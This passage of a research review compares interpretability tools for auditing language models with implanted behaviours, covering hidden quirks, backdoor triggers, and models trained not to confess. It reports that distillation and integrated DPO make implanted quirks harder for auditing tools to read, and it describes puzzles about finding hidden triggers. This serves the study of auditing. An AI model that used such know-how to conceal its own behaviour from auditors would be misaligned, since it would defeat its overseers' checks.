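| Simple gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE features, ranked by distinctiveness | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

For example, the descriptions of the most distinctive SAE features mentioned condition about 110 times per case when the rule did not involve it and 123 times when it did. They never mentioned colour, even when the rule depended on it.

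Zhong and colleagues conclude that most of the tools track what the model represents, while gradients track what it uses to decide. This fits the results for the logit lens and the distinctive SAE features well. It doesn't explain the last row, because those features were chosen by their effect on the decision. Their descriptions rarely mentioned any of the fields, so putting the features into words may have lost the information. Zhong and colleagues also left circuit tracing out of the analysis, so its failure remains unexplained, even though it is supposed to show how a model reaches its output.

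### Does failure here imply failure elsewhere?

Zhong and colleagues argue that a method that struggles in such a simple setting is unlikely to work in a real audit. The *Pando* recap describes the negative results as more trustworthy than the positive ones, because each field has its own tokens in the input, which makes gradients unusually easy to use. In a real audit, the cause of a decision may not correspond to particular words.

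Pando is harder than a real audit in some ways, which weakens the argument. The SAEs and the circuit tracer's components were trained on the original Gemma, before it learned the rules, so they may have no feature for what the fine-tuning added. They might do better on behaviour that a model already had when they were trained. The rules are also arbitrary. There may be no recognisable concept for "used and cheap, or new and expensive", whereas a hidden objective can involve one, such as the reward-model errors in Anthropic's auditing game. Results from a 2-billion-parameter model also may not hold for much larger ones.

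Another objection is that a tool's score depends on how well GPT-5.1 uses its output. In one published example, the attribution scores correctly ranked drivetrain, horsepower and colour as the top three fields, but GPT-5.1 left horsepower out of the rule, and its accuracy was 75%. The outcome can also vary greatly between runs. *How to train your model organism*, which retrained some of Pando's models, ran RelP five times on one model with a three-field rule and got accuracies from 47% to 87%. Averaging over 240 models reduces this problem in the overall comparison, but the result for any single model means little.

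Zhong and colleagues tried to improve the pipeline by testing five ways of selecting SAE features and having an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 variations on the investigator. The best variation was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than RelP, and the agent's attempts to use SAE features made the results worse. This makes it less likely that a simple change of prompt would much improve the other tools' results.

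The agent also proposed changing the fields in the inputs to see how the model responded, but the researchers told it this was against the rules. The restriction keeps the comparison fair, but it excludes an obvious black-box experiment. Someone auditing a real model could change a car from used to new, leave everything else the same and see whether the decision changed. Investigators would learn much more from ten well-chosen cases than from ten random ones, so RelP's advantage might shrink or disappear if they could choose their own.

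Karvonen and colleagues provide better evidence that the negative results extend beyond Pando, since they tested natural behaviours in a model with 27 billion parameters. They compared each tool with a predictor that saw the same transcript without the tool. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but rarely connected them. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder explicitly stated the connection for only 0.6% of the claims in which editing the prompt changed the behaviour.

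Karvonen and colleagues also checked four published cases in which this kind of tool had suggested why a model behaved strangely. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour, without the tool's output, and asked for five possible causes. For every case and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. An investigator could probably have thought of the right cause without looking inside the model, though the tool may still have helped to confirm it.

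One proposed explanation for why activation tools do better on implanted behaviours is that fine-tuning often leaves a concept in the activations that is unrelated to the prompt, so an investigator only has to notice it. Pando's rules are implanted too, but every prompt mentions all ten fields, so a field that appears in a tool's output never looks out of place. Pando's negative results are therefore most relevant to audits of which part of an input caused a decision. They are much weaker evidence about whether a tool can detect a hidden objective that the conversation never mentions.

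## How the way a behaviour is implanted changes how easily it is found

AuditBench's white-box tools helped more with models trained on documents than with models trained on transcripts, so a tool's score depends partly on how the designer implanted the behaviour. Other researchers have studied why some kinds of training make the behaviour easy to find, and whether different training would make a fairer test.

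### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Makers of model organisms usually take a finished language model and train it further on examples that all concern one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 such models with the models they came from. They ran both versions on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens:

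$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a text and $j$ is a position in it. If the variations from text to text are independent and centre on zero, averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks them about a hundredfold but doesn't shrink a shift that is the same on every text.

To read this shift, Minder and colleagues inserted it into the model's activations at the end of a prompt made of repeated words, which leads the model to name what the shift represents. They also added it to the activations while the model wrote replies. One model had learned a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. The first method produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for this model, and when the researchers added the shift during a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about a "cozy cat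 coffee". An AI agent with these readings did more than twice as well at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as well on specific details. *Diff Mining* finds similar traces in the models' output, again on unrelated text, by comparing the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens.

Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the shift in activations. Suppose every training document is about baking cakes. The model can then reduce its error on all of them by shifting its activations towards "cake" on every input, and there is no other training text on which this would increase its error. When they removed the shift, the models got worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data, which fits this explanation.

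Such a trace makes a challenge too easy because an investigator can identify the topic without learning when the behaviour occurs or how the model produces it. A fault that developed during broad, varied training might not leave a constant shift. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the shift, but sometimes also stopped the model from fully learning the intended behaviour.

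### One quirk, seven kinds of training

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) implanted the same three harmless quirks in several ways to test how much the training method matters. The quirks were giving false advice about baking cakes (such as setting the oven to 450°F), favouring Italian dishes in discussions of food, and bringing up submarines in discussions of war. The researchers trained 61 models from two small language models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters.

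| Method | Examples the model learns from | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Replies that show the quirk | With and without unrelated data |
| Synthetic documents | Articles, advertisements and other texts that convey the quirk | With and without unrelated data |
| Preference training | Pairs of replies, one with the quirk and one without | With and without unrelated data |
| Integrated preference training | Similar pairs, placed among the data from the model's original training | One |

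The preference training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one reply over another. For a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$ to the same prompt, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the model gives a reply now and gave it before training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If training makes both replies twice as likely, the two logarithms cancel and the loss stays the same. In the cake data, the two replies differ only in one false fact, so a general push towards "cake" would barely reduce the loss. DPO may therefore leave less of a trace when both replies share the topic. For the Italian food quirk, a general push towards the topic would not cancel in this way, because only the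 preferred reply mentions Italian food.

Integrated training is meant to imitate how a quirk might arise by accident. OLMo's training data are public, so Szablewski and colleagues could repeat its original DPO stage, which used 378,301 pairs, with the quirk in less than 2.5% of them. The other methods start from a finished model. Gemma's training data are not available, so the researchers added OLMo's DPO stage to the finished Gemma model, which is a less faithful imitation.

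### Matching how often the quirk appears

A quirk that appears in most replies is easier to find than one that appears in a few, whatever the training method. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all the models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. On 435 test prompts about the relevant subject, the OLMo models gave false cake advice in roughly 30% of replies, favoured Italian food in 12% and mentioned submarines in 77%. Every model was within six percentage points of the integrated model with the same quirk, except the document-trained cake models, which were slightly lower. On 1,000 ordinary prompts, the quirks appeared in 0.14% of replies on average.

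Szablewski and colleagues also gave a language model samples of ordinary replies and asked it to guess the quirk. It did well only on the submarine models trained on documents, which the researchers then left out of their main results.

AuditBench did not match its models in this way. Some of the difference between its document-trained and transcript-trained models may therefore come from how strongly they show their behaviours.

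### Reading the quirk from activations

Szablewski and colleagues tried activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and a newer tool called the Jacobian lens. The logit lens applies $W_U$, the model's final word-scoring matrix, to an earlier layer without allowing for what the later layers usually do to the activations. The Jacobian lens corrects for this first:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right], \qquad \text{prediction} = \text{softmax}(W_U J_\ell h_\ell)$$

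The matrix $J_\ell$ records how much, on average, each number in the final layer changes when a number in layer $\ell$ changes slightly. Suppose a middle layer represents "submarine" as (1, 0), the later layers swap the two numbers, and $W_U$ reads "submarine" from the second number. The logit lens applies $W_U$ without the swap, so it reads a 0 and misses the word. The Jacobian lens multiplies by $J_\ell$ first, which performs the swap and gives (0, 1), so it detects the word. At the last layer there are no later layers to account for, so the two lenses agree.

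In the main comparison, each tool worked on the difference between a model's activations and those of a reference model without the quirk. The oracles' prompts were unrelated to the quirks. A language model that had not been told the quirk read the oracles' descriptions and guessed it. Accuracy is the share of judgements in which the guess was marked correct.

### Distilled models are harder to read

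The 96 additional models came from distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's replies. Szablewski and colleagues always used different base models for student and teacher, pairing OLMo students with Gemma teachers and Gemma students with OLMo teachers. This avoids subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from apparently unrelated data, as the cat-loving model did. The researchers also matched each student's expression rate to its teacher's.

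| Models | Accuracy with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO models only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO-trained teachers | 5.6% |

Integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest score for oracles and steering with nearly every quirk and both base models. Students of ordinary DPO teachers were just as hard to read, with a score of 6.0%, and took far fewer resources to make because they didn't require repeating a whole stage of the original training.

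Szablewski and colleagues suggest that hand-made training data have an unnatural style that leaves a mark, whereas a student learns the quirk from replies in its teacher's ordinary style. But the oracles easily read students whose teachers were only instructed to show the quirk, not trained to. This counts against the explanation, because these students also learned from a model's own replies. The comparison is imperfect, because some of the instructed teachers and their students showed the quirk too often on unrelated prompts, and some students were easy to identify from their replies alone.

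Some kinds of investigation can still find a behaviour after distillation. Prasanna and colleagues trained distilled copies of AuditBench models, and direct questioning exposed the copies more easily than the originals, even though the originals had learned not to confess and shared a base model with the copies.

### What mixing and the base model change

Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing unrelated data with quirk data did not consistently make quirks harder to read, although earlier work by Minder and colleagues had suggested it would. They mixed the two in equal amounts and used activation oracles to compare eight pairs of OLMo models. Mixing clearly reduced the oracles' accuracy in two pairs, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

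Matching expression rates may partly explain this. Unrelated data can dilute the quirk, so a model trained on mixed data may need more quirk examples to show it as often. The DPO-trained cake model was trained on about 6,750 quirk pairs when they were mixed with other data and 2,688 when they were not. The extra examples could restore some of the trace that mixing removes. The proportion may also matter, since the integrated models were trained on roughly 40 to 80 ordinary pairs for each quirk pair. About 36% of the examples in one source of unrelated data were duplicates, which adds some doubt.

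No ranking of the training methods held for all three quirks, and switching from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed the ranking. New synthetic data for the submarine quirk generally made it harder to read, even with the same training method and expression rate. The order of the training examples mattered much less, but the researchers tested this only on the cake quirk, which was hard to read under most methods and so left little room for variation.

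Access to a reference model often mattered more than how the behaviour was implanted. In the submarine model trained on unmixed transcripts, the logit lens put 69% of the probability on relevant words when applied to the difference between the model and its reference, compared with about 0.001% at the same layer without the reference. Sparse autoencoders gave little useful signal even with a reference. On unrelated prompts, only one of 12 Gemma models scored even slightly above the noise level.

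### Checking the rest of the model

A model can show the intended behaviour at the right rate and still be a poor stand-in for a real one. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* called for more natural model organisms in June 2026. In October, Wang, Bau and Wallace proposed specific checks in *How to train your model organism*. They ask for three things:

- **The behaviour is installed.** The model shows it when the trigger is present and rarely when the trigger is absent.
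- **The model keeps its abilities.** It does about as well as its base model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, in which a language model grades its chat replies.
- **Its output looks natural.** Its reasoning should be hard to tell apart from the base model's, and its activations should not give the behaviour away on unrelated text.

To score the reasoning, a language model sees solutions to school mathematics problems and guesses which of the two models wrote each one. If it is right in a proportion $d$ of cases, the naturalness score is

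$$\min\big(2(1-d),\ 1\big)$$

A judge guessing at random gives $d = 0.5$ and a naturalness score of 1. On 80 of Pando's released models, all trained to give decisions without reasons, the judge was right about 77% of the time, which puts their average naturalness at 46.7% of the base model's. Their chat quality was 85.7% of the base model's. This damage is easy to miss because Pando selected the models by the accuracy of their decisions.

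Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained all 80 models on the same rules with DPO. Chat quality rose to about 94% of the base model's and naturalness to about 88%. The mixed versions in Pando's release had done worse than the unmixed ones. The judge could identify the reasoning 97–99% of the time in three models whose training included general chat data. Three others, trained with web text mixed in, kept only about 63% of the base model's chat quality.

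### Merging back towards the base model

Their other remedy is to average the trained model's weights with the base model's:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{base}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

With $q = 0.8$, a weight that training had moved from 0.50 to 0.60 ends up at 0.58. The method works if the last part of the change harms the model's other abilities more than it helps the intended behaviour.

Wang, Bau and Wallace tested merging on new models made from Llama 3.1 8B with implanted medical biases, such as choosing aggressive treatment for young patients. At $q = 0.8$, one model with this bias still gave the biased answer about as often as before merging, but at $q = 0.6$ and below it no longer met the researchers' minimum of 60%. Over the range of $q$ they tried, its medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the base model's.

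Merged models had the best average validation scores for all three biases, but the gains over unmerged DPO models were small: 0.970 against 0.958 for age, 0.987 against 0.982 for race, and 0.983 against 0.980 for gender. Only 58 of the 315 merged models showed their bias reliably enough to count, compared with 34 of the 72 unmerged models. Designers who merge models therefore have to test the behaviour again afterwards.

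Merging probably does not remove the trace that Minder and colleagues found. Shrinking the weight change by a fifth should shrink the activation difference by roughly a fifth without changing its direction much, and their tools adjust the strength of the difference anyway. The medical models could not be used to test this, because their activations revealed almost nothing about the biases even before merging.

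### More realistic, and harder or easier to read?

According to Szablewski and colleagues, more realistic training often makes a quirk harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace seem to find the opposite, since the logit lens worked better on models that stayed closer to their base. Across 19 models, the rank correlation between MMLU score and the lens's success was +0.76.

The 19 models are OLMo models that Szablewski and colleagues had trained, so the two results do not come from different quirks or different base models. The main difference is how the researchers used the tool. The correlation of +0.76 holds only for the logit lens without a reference model, and it was +0.16 with one. For activation oracles, the correlation was −0.08 with a reference model and −0.31 without one. Only the +0.76 correlation differs reliably from zero.

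The submarine models show how much this matters. The table gives their MMLU scores relative to the base model, from Wang, Bau and Wallace, and the probability that the logit lens put on relevant words at its best layer, from Szablewski and colleagues:

| Training | MMLU | Logit lens with a reference | Logit lens without a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 1.000 | 0.034 | 0.0008 |
| DPO, unmixed | 0.996 | 0.208 | 0.0005 |
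| DPO, mixed | 0.995 | 0.095 | 0.0005 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 0.978 | 0.687 | 0.0002 |
| Transcripts, mixed | 0.921 | 0.162 | 0.0002 |

Of the five models, the integrated one is the hardest to read with a reference and the easiest without one, though its probability without a reference is still below 0.001, with a standard error of 0.0003. For the cake quirk, most of the readings without a reference were exactly zero. The untrained OLMo model mentions submarines in 21% of its replies about war, so some of the faint vocabulary in the last column may have been present before any quirk was implanted.

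Another problem is that the sample combines two groups, nine models trained with DPO and ten trained on transcripts or documents. A randomly chosen DPO model scores higher than a randomly chosen model from the other group 90% of the time on MMLU and 96% of the time on legibility to the logit lens. Wang, Bau and Wallace acknowledge that this split accounts for most of the correlation. DPO may both preserve ability and make the quirk more legible to the logit lens, without either effect causing the other.

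Their retrained Pando models provide better evidence, because the two models in each pair have the same rule. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose MMLU and chat scores improved most. Changes in the four validation scores explained 25% of the variation in the lens's improvement, beyond what the depth of the decision tree explained. In one model, the brand of the car usually decided the answer. After retraining, "BMW" moved much nearer the top of the lens's list in the cases where a BMW led to a No. The investigator's accuracy rose from 56% to 76%. Of the nine methods they tested, only the logit lens showed a robust link between its improvement and the changes in validation scores.

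Comparing the original Pando models with one another would have been misleading, because some had learned simpler rules than others. Simple rules are easier to guess and also do less damage to a model that learns them, so the more capable models seemed easier to investigate there too. The same was true for an investigator that saw only ten of a model's decisions and never used the model, so the model's ability could not have helped it. Once Wang, Bau and Wallace controlled for how simple each rule was, the correlations disappeared.

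Their results on medical models don't give a general answer either. Among models with the racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more about those with higher medical accuracy (+0.49). Among models with the gender bias, it revealed less about those with better chat quality (−0.40).

The researchers also mean different things by "realistic". Szablewski and colleagues use it to describe how the quirk got into the model, while Wang, Bau and Wallace use it to describe how closely the finished model resembles its base. Integrated DPO does well on both, but a model could keep all its abilities and still have learned its quirk from a thousand artificial examples. Resemblance to the base is also an imperfect measure of how natural a model is, since ordinary training can damage a model's abilities as well as give it bad habits.

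The remaining disagreement is fairly small. More realistic training seems to hide a quirk from tools that compare a model with a reference, at least in small models with harmless quirks. Some evidence suggests that a less damaged model is easier to read with the logit lens alone, but when the behaviour is a quirk rather than a decision rule, the signal is too weak to be of much use to an auditor.

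### Choosing a training method

Both groups advise against judging a tool on models from a single training method. Designers should also report how often each model shows its behaviour, with and without the trigger. Szablewski and colleagues also ask designers to match these rates across the models they compare. Wang, Bau and Wallace only required their medical models to pass a minimum, so some of the variation in their audits could come from how strongly each model shows the bias.

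DPO had an advantage in both studies. In one it preserved more of the models' abilities, and in the other its students were the hardest to interpret. But it can't simply replace ordinary fine-tuning, because Wang, Bau and Wallace had to add a term that directly rewards the preferred reply. Without that term, models trained on the age bias gave biased answers 17% of the time on average, below the untrained model's 30%, and many replies broke down into repetition.

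Neither group supports mixing in unrelated data as a standard remedy. Szablewski and colleagues found that its effect on legibility was unpredictable. Wang, Bau and Wallace found that it made the medical models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models picked up the formatting of the chat data. With one set of chat data, 11.1% of the models' solutions used bullet points, compared with 1.5% of the base model's. Minder and colleagues did remove most of the trace this way, so a designer who finds a strong trace has reason to try it and then check both the trace and the model's other output.

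The groups disagree about what to build next. Szablewski and colleagues recommend distilled models as hard tests that take few resources to build, while Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend merging to keep a model close to its base. The discussion of *Three types of model organism* distinguishes model organisms meant as a worst case, which must be difficult but need not be realistic, from those meant to behave like the real thing, which must be realistic but need not be difficult. Distilled models suit the first purpose and merged models the second, although nobody has yet shown that a naturally arising fault looks like either. Designers of both kinds should also report results without a reference model, because auditors will not always have one.

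## Writing puzzles for human solvers

A puzzle for people can be much less realistic than a challenge for testing auditing tools. The puzzle's designer has to choose the task, the size of the network, the methods solvers may use and the form of the answer.

### ARENA's monthly problems

*Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp* (Callum McDougall, 2023) collects five puzzles that accompany the first chapter of the ARENA course. Solvers receive a small transformer and a description of its task, and try to explain how the model performs it. Casper had not told solvers what the task was. McDougall's tasks were finding the first unique character in a string, adding numbers, sorting a list, tracking the sign of a running total, and working out how far the letters of a coded text had been shifted.

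In the first-unique-character puzzle, the network must output at each position the earliest character that has appeared only once so far. For the string a, b, a, c, b, the correct outputs are a, a, b, b, c. The network has two layers with three attention heads each and no MLPs, so a solver can inspect every head.

McDougall asked for a written solution in any sensible format, such as a notebook. It had to describe what the important heads attend to and what they pass on, with evidence such as attention plots or ablations. As a hint, solvers could read the solution to an earlier puzzle about palindromes and reuse its code. Solvers can learn a method from this kind of hint without being given the answer, unlike the image that let someone find one of Casper's rules without studying the network. The network was correct about 99% of the time, and McDougall left its flaws in because inputs that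 a network gets wrong can help show how it works.

The addition puzzle has an elegant mechanism. To add two numbers, the network needs to know which pairs of digits add up to 10 or more and so carry a one. McDougall's solution, in *Mech Interp Challenge*, describes a head that ranks the digits in this order:

$$0 > 9 > 1 > 8 > 2 > 7 > 3 > 6 > 4 > 5$$

The head attends to whichever of the two digits comes earlier in the ranking. If that digit is 5 or more, the pair carries. With 7 and 4, the head attends to 7, and the sum of 11 carries. With 7 and 2, it attends to 2, and the sum of 9 does not. The rule works for every pair. For example, if the head attends to 2, the other digit must be between 2 and 7, so the sum cannot be more than 9.

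McDougall also suspected that the network used trigonometric identities to add digits as positions around a circle, but did not have time to verify this, so the published solution was partly a hypothesis. The puzzle attracted fewer strong entries than the previous month's, which McDougall attributed to its difficulty. The next network, which sorted lists, had only one layer with two heads, and McDougall expected solvers to explain it completely.

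A designer can also adjust the difficulty without changing the network's size. The puzzle about shifted letters came in three versions, with training text ranging from common three-letter words to ordinary writing from the web. McDougall sometimes learned from open-ended answers too. In the running-total puzzle, a solver showed that 100% accuracy was possible without the network's MLP, which McDougall would not have predicted.

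### Counting letters with 9,600 parameters

The Bau Lab, David Bau's interpretability research group, started a similar monthly series in April 2026. In a meeting recorded that March, members of the Bau Lab (2026) said that nobody can fully understand a real language model, but people can fully understand networks this small and find it very satisfying. The puzzles would also let students who write to the lab asking to do research show what their work is like. The lab had not decided whether it would solve each puzzle before releasing it.

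Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026) has two networks that find the largest number in a list. The easier one has a single layer and handles numbers from 0 to 9. The other has two layers and reads numbers up to 99 as separate digits, so it first has to combine each pair of digits. The lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026) has a network that counts the different letters in a sequence of ten, drawn from a to j. Solvers had until the end of May to submit a clear notebook with labelled plots.

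The May network has two layers with four attention heads each, and no MLPs or position information. Its vocabulary has 22 tokens: ten letters, ten possible counts, a beginning marker and a final marker where the network gives its answer. Each token enters as a list of 32 numbers. The network needs one table to turn tokens into these lists, another to turn its final activations into scores, and four attention matrices per layer, which gives

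$$2 \times (22 \times 32) + 8 \times (32 \times 32) = 9{,}600$$

A published solution, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, found that the network divides the letters into four groups and counts each group with a different second-layer head:

| Letters | What happens in the first layer | What the second-layer head does |
|---|---|---|
| b | b stays separate from the other letters | Attends to b if present, otherwise to the beginning marker |
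| f | f stays mostly separate | Attends to f if present, otherwise to d, g or h |
| a, d, g, h | Later positions record which of these have appeared | Reads the record from near the end |
| c, e, i, j | The final marker's position records which of these have appeared | Attends less to the beginning marker as more of them appear |

In the first layer, no other letter attends to b, and b attends only to itself or the beginning marker, so a second-layer head can easily detect b. The head's output raises the predicted count by one when b is present compared with when it is absent. Repeats don't raise the count further, because the head splits its attention among the copies of b and their average is about the same as one copy.

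Each first-layer head attends to one of the letters a, d, g and h. Once that letter has appeared, every later letter except b and f attends to it and copies information about it. Positions near the end therefore hold the most information about these four letters.

The mechanism for c, e, i and j is less direct. Each first-layer head copies one of these letters to the final marker's position. The copied vectors point almost exactly opposite to the query, the vector that determines where this position attends in the second layer, so they partly cancel it. This weakens attention to the beginning marker. Because that attention pushes the prediction towards low counts, each different letter raises the predicted count by about one.

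For the sequence b, a, a, c, f, a, h, c, b, a, the four heads should add 1 for b, 1 for f, 2 for a and h together, and 1 for c, for a total of 5.

The solver tested this division by replacing one second-layer head's output with its mean. Accuracy fell to 0% on sequences containing letters from that head's group and stayed at 100% on sequences without them. The prediction fell by about the number of different letters from the group in the sequence, so removing the head for a, d, g and h in the example should give about 3. Accuracy was 100% when the solver made this head attend to the last letter other than b or f, where the record is complete, and 0.2% when the solver made it attend to the first.

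The explanation of c, e, i and j is less complete. The score that controls attention to the beginning marker is 19.2 when none of these letters is present, and 11.6, 8.9, 6.3 and 3.6 when one, two, three and four of them are. The first letter lowers the score by 7.6 and each of the others lowers it by about 2.7, so these scores alone do not explain why the count rises by one with each letter. A full explanation would also need the scores of the competing positions, because softmax computes attention from the differences between scores.

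Counting doesn't require b to have its own head, and nobody planted this division. A network trained from different random weights would probably group the letters differently. McDougall's first-unique-character network also divided its alphabet among the second-layer heads. One head handled a and c, another handled d, e, f and j, and the third handled the rest. A marker has to judge the solver's experiments because there is no planted division to compare an answer against.

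### Capture-the-flag puzzles

Judging experiments takes time and expertise. Alejandro Acelas designed three puzzles, modelled on capture-the-flag contests in computer security, that a computer can score. In those contests, solvers break into a system to recover a hidden piece of text, called the flag, which proves they succeeded. In Acelas's puzzles, solvers upload either a network's weights or a program that labels inputs, and a contest website scores their entry on examples they have not seen.

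**Repairing a palindrome classifier.** Acelas took McDougall's palindrome network, which has two layers with two heads each, and set all the weights in one first-layer head to zero. Solvers have to work out what is missing and set the head's weights by hand so that the network recognises palindromes of 20 tokens. The score measures the repaired network's accuracy.

The rules forbid gradient descent, which could find working weights without anyone understanding the network. They also forbid looking at the original weights, which are public. Copying the original head would not earn full marks anyway, because the original network misclassified some sequences. Acelas believes a different setting of the head can make the network classify every sequence correctly. The organiser cannot enforce the ban on gradient descent, because a file of weights does not show whether the solver used it.

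**Predicting behaviour on longer inputs.** This network adds binary numbers of one or two digits, written with the smallest digit first, so that 3 + 1 = 4 becomes 11 + 10 = 001. Acelas trained it to do a different but related task on longer sequences, with numbers of up to seven digits. Solvers may run the network only on sequences of nine tokens, but have to write a program that predicts its output on sequences of 24 tokens. The score measures how often the program's predictions are right.

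Solvers may not take the shortcut of running the network on longer sequences or carrying out the same matrix multiplications separately. They receive every learned parameter, including those for the later positions, so the rule relies on their honesty. A solver could also guess several related tasks without using the weights and submit a program for each. If the website accepted repeated entries, the solver could tell from the scores which guess was right.

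**Finding five exceptions.** This network reads 12 numbers and normally copies every other one. Acelas also trained it to recognise five rare patterns and copy a different set of six numbers for each. For example, it might copy the first three and last three numbers if all 12 are multiples of 3. About 10,000 sequences fit each pattern, and together the patterns make up less than 0.001% of possible inputs. The score measures a program's accuracy on several hundred sequences from each pattern, so a solver has to find the general rule, not just a few examples.

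The rules forbid running the network on huge numbers of inputs and sorting the unusual outputs. Acelas suggests a limit of 1,000 inputs per batch but admits that the rule is hard to define precisely. A random batch of that size would contain an exception less than 1% of the time. But a solver who ran 10,000 such batches might find up to 100 exceptions, and the organiser would see only the final program.

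Acelas thought that a person with some experience could complete the palindrome repair in a weekend. Acelas had made only preliminary attempts at the other two puzzles and warned that they might be impossible with the tools of the time. If nobody solved them, it would be hard to tell whether the solvers lacked skill or the puzzles had no solution within the rules.

### A network with one right answer

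In February 2025, the trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle whose answer anyone can check immediately. Solvers received a complete network that reads text and outputs 0 for almost every input, including the sample "vegetable dog". Jane Street suggested starting with the last two layers. It did not state the goal, but the natural one was to find an input that gives a different output. Gradients could not help, because almost every small change leaves the output at 0.

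All the weights were whole numbers, so somebody must have designed the network by hand. The last two layers compare 16 numbers, each between 0 and 255, with 16 fixed targets. For a number $v$ and its target $x$, they compute

$$\text{ReLU}(v-x-1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(v-x) + \text{ReLU}(v-x+1)$$

This equals 1 if $v = x$ and 0 if $v$ is any other whole number. The final neuron adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it is positive only if every number matches. Solvers can read the targets directly from the biases of the second-to-last layer.

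They then had to find a text that produces those 16 numbers. Jane Street describes how a university student named Alex did this. He first tried to solve the network by computer as a large set of equations. Merging redundant neurons reduced it from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still did not finish. Another program reduced a later version from 200,000 true-or-false variables to 20,000 and then got no further.

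Alex then thought about how someone would design a puzzle to resist this kind of search. He guessed that the network computed a hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length and is very hard to reverse. The pattern of the network's layer widths repeated 32 times, which fitted several standard hash functions. He ran these functions on test inputs, and the output of one, MD5, matched the values in the network's second-to-last layer.

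Jane Street had left hints that the answer was two lower-case English words, so Alex could test pairs of words with an ordinary MD5 program. His first list of 10,000 words gave 100 million pairs, but none of them was the answer. He then spent two days tracing a fault that made the network miscalculate MD5 for inputs longer than 32 characters. Jane Street had not intended the fault and called his discovery extraordinary, but it did not help him solve the puzzle. He found the answer by using a longer word list. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026) gives the answer as "bitter lesson", from the title of an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton.

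An answer like this is easy to mark, and a solver is very unlikely to guess it. There are far more possible texts than hashes, so other inputs almost certainly produce the same hash, but finding one would be impractical.

The drawback is that the answer reveals little about what the solver understood. Alex's analysis of the fault was probably his most impressive work, but it would have earned nothing if he had not found the two words. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* describes a route that used only the last two of the 2,721 layers and a list of candidate phrases. The candidates came from Sutton's essay, so the search was easy for anyone who already suspected the answer. The puzzle also gives no practice with the irregular weights that training produces.

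Jane Street's next puzzle also had a definite answer but used a trained network. As *I Dropped a Neural Net* explains, solvers received 97 pieces of a network in random order, along with 10,000 data points, and had to put the network back together. Most of the pieces belonged to 48 blocks, each with an input layer and an output layer. Even someone who could tell the two kinds of layer apart would face $48! \times 48!$, or about $10^{122}$, possible arrangements. *Humpty Dumpty Successfully Annealed with Aid of Hungarian Algorithm and SVD* (2026) describes a solution reached with extensive help from the AI coding tool Claude Code. Its author declares on their honour that they switched off web search and consulted no outside solutions, which readers have to take on trust.

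A definite answer is harder to arrange when the network is a language model. Jane Street later trained hidden triggers into several language models, and *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes one solver's attempt to find them. The solver multiplied the difference between the warm-up model's weights and its base model's weights by about five, which is the merging formula with $q$ at about 5. The model then consistently recited the golden ratio in words.

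The solver found that the unmagnified model did the same in response to questions about the digits of π and some questions about other constants. Because these prompts all produced the same response, the solver could not tell whether any of them was the intended one. The organisers later revealed that the trigger was π to a certain number of decimal places.

### Marking explanations and scoring answers

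The network in BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* detects eight properties of a sentence, such as whether it mentions food. At one layer, it represents seven of them as directions. Solvers had to identify the eighth, explain how the network represents it, and train another network with an even stranger representation. About 150 people submitted correct answers, and BlueDot awarded six prizes of $250 to $1,000.

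The eighth property was whether the sentence mentions a country. This answer is easy to mark, but a random guess would be right one time in eight. Explanations reveal more, and two published ones look quite different. *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle submission*, a prize-winning entry, found that sentences mentioning a country lie near the centre of a plane and other sentences lie further out. *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* describes the representation as an XOR with food, in which the direction indicating a country reverses when the sentence mentions food.

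A simplified example with invented positions along one line shows how both can be right:

| Sentence mentions | Position | Position, with its sign reversed if there is no food |
|---|---|---|
| Food only | 2 | 2 |
| Food and a country | 1 | 1 |
| A country only | −1 | 1 |
| Neither | −2 | 2 |

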